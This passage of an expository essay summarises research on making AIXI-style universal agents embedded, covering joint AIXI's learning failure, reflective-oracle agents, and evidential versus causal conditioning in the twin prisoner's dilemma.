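The idealised agent AIXI predicts percepts and treats its own actions as inputs from outside. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study what they call the most direct way of making it an embedded agent. Each hypothesis of their *joint AIXI* predicts both actions and percepts, as a single alternating sequence, and the agent plans using the resulting conditional probabilities.

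When joint AIXI acts, hypotheses that gave the action a higher probability gain weight relative to those that gave it a lower one. If two hypotheses start with equal weight and give the action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, those probabilities become their new weights, and the agent's expectations about the next percept change accordingly. Wyeth and Hutter therefore classify joint AIXI as a kind of action-evidential agent.

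Wyeth and Hutter compare ordinary and joint AIXI in a very simple environment, where each percept is a copy of the action just taken. Ordinary AIXI's predictions become reliable whatever actions it takes. For at least one sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never become reliable, although the rule is obvious to a person. No computer program could generate such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter consider it anyway because joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them describes the source of its actions. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence.

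The failure also arises because some of the programs behind the hypotheses stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. If the agent rescales them to add up to 1 at every step, it learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Actions are still ordinary events after the rescaling, so treating them that way cannot be the reason the agent fails to learn in the copying example. Whether rescaling also works in environments that involve chance is an open problem.

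Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give an agent hypotheses that can describe the agent itself. They do this with *reflective oracles*, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. If the true universe, agent included, is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge to the truth. This is guaranteed only for the history the agent lives through, so its predictions about actions it never takes may remain wrong.

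Like Everitt and colleagues' action-evidential agent, this agent conditions on its next action. A causal agent would instead update on percepts but not on actions. Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for conditioning: it allows new forms of cooperation, and it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support interventions. The second reason is one of convenience, and the prize-or-frog example shows how such models can go wrong when they learn from someone else's records. An agent that learns from its own history is better protected, because it can find out whether its own choices are correlated with the prize.

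The agent has credences about its own actions, but in the basic version of the model they don't affect its choice, much as the act's probability cancels in Jeffrey's formula. They only have to be positive. Meulemans and colleagues note that one hypothesis on which everything happens at random is enough to ensure this. But that hypothesis is a poor basis for evaluating an action. If every other hypothesis rules the action out, conditioning on the action makes the agent certain that it lives in a random universe. The action's score then reflects that conclusion, as with the path that only a damaged agent would take.

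The case for cooperation relies on the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An evidential agent, which conditions on its own choice, expects the copy to match it and so cooperates, while a causal agent treats the copy's choice as outside its influence and defects. Unlike the model in the prize-or-frog example, the evidential agent is not mistaken about whose action it is conditioning on, since the two choices will match. Everitt and colleagues had already noted that their causal graphs leave out this link between copies because it is logical rather than causal.
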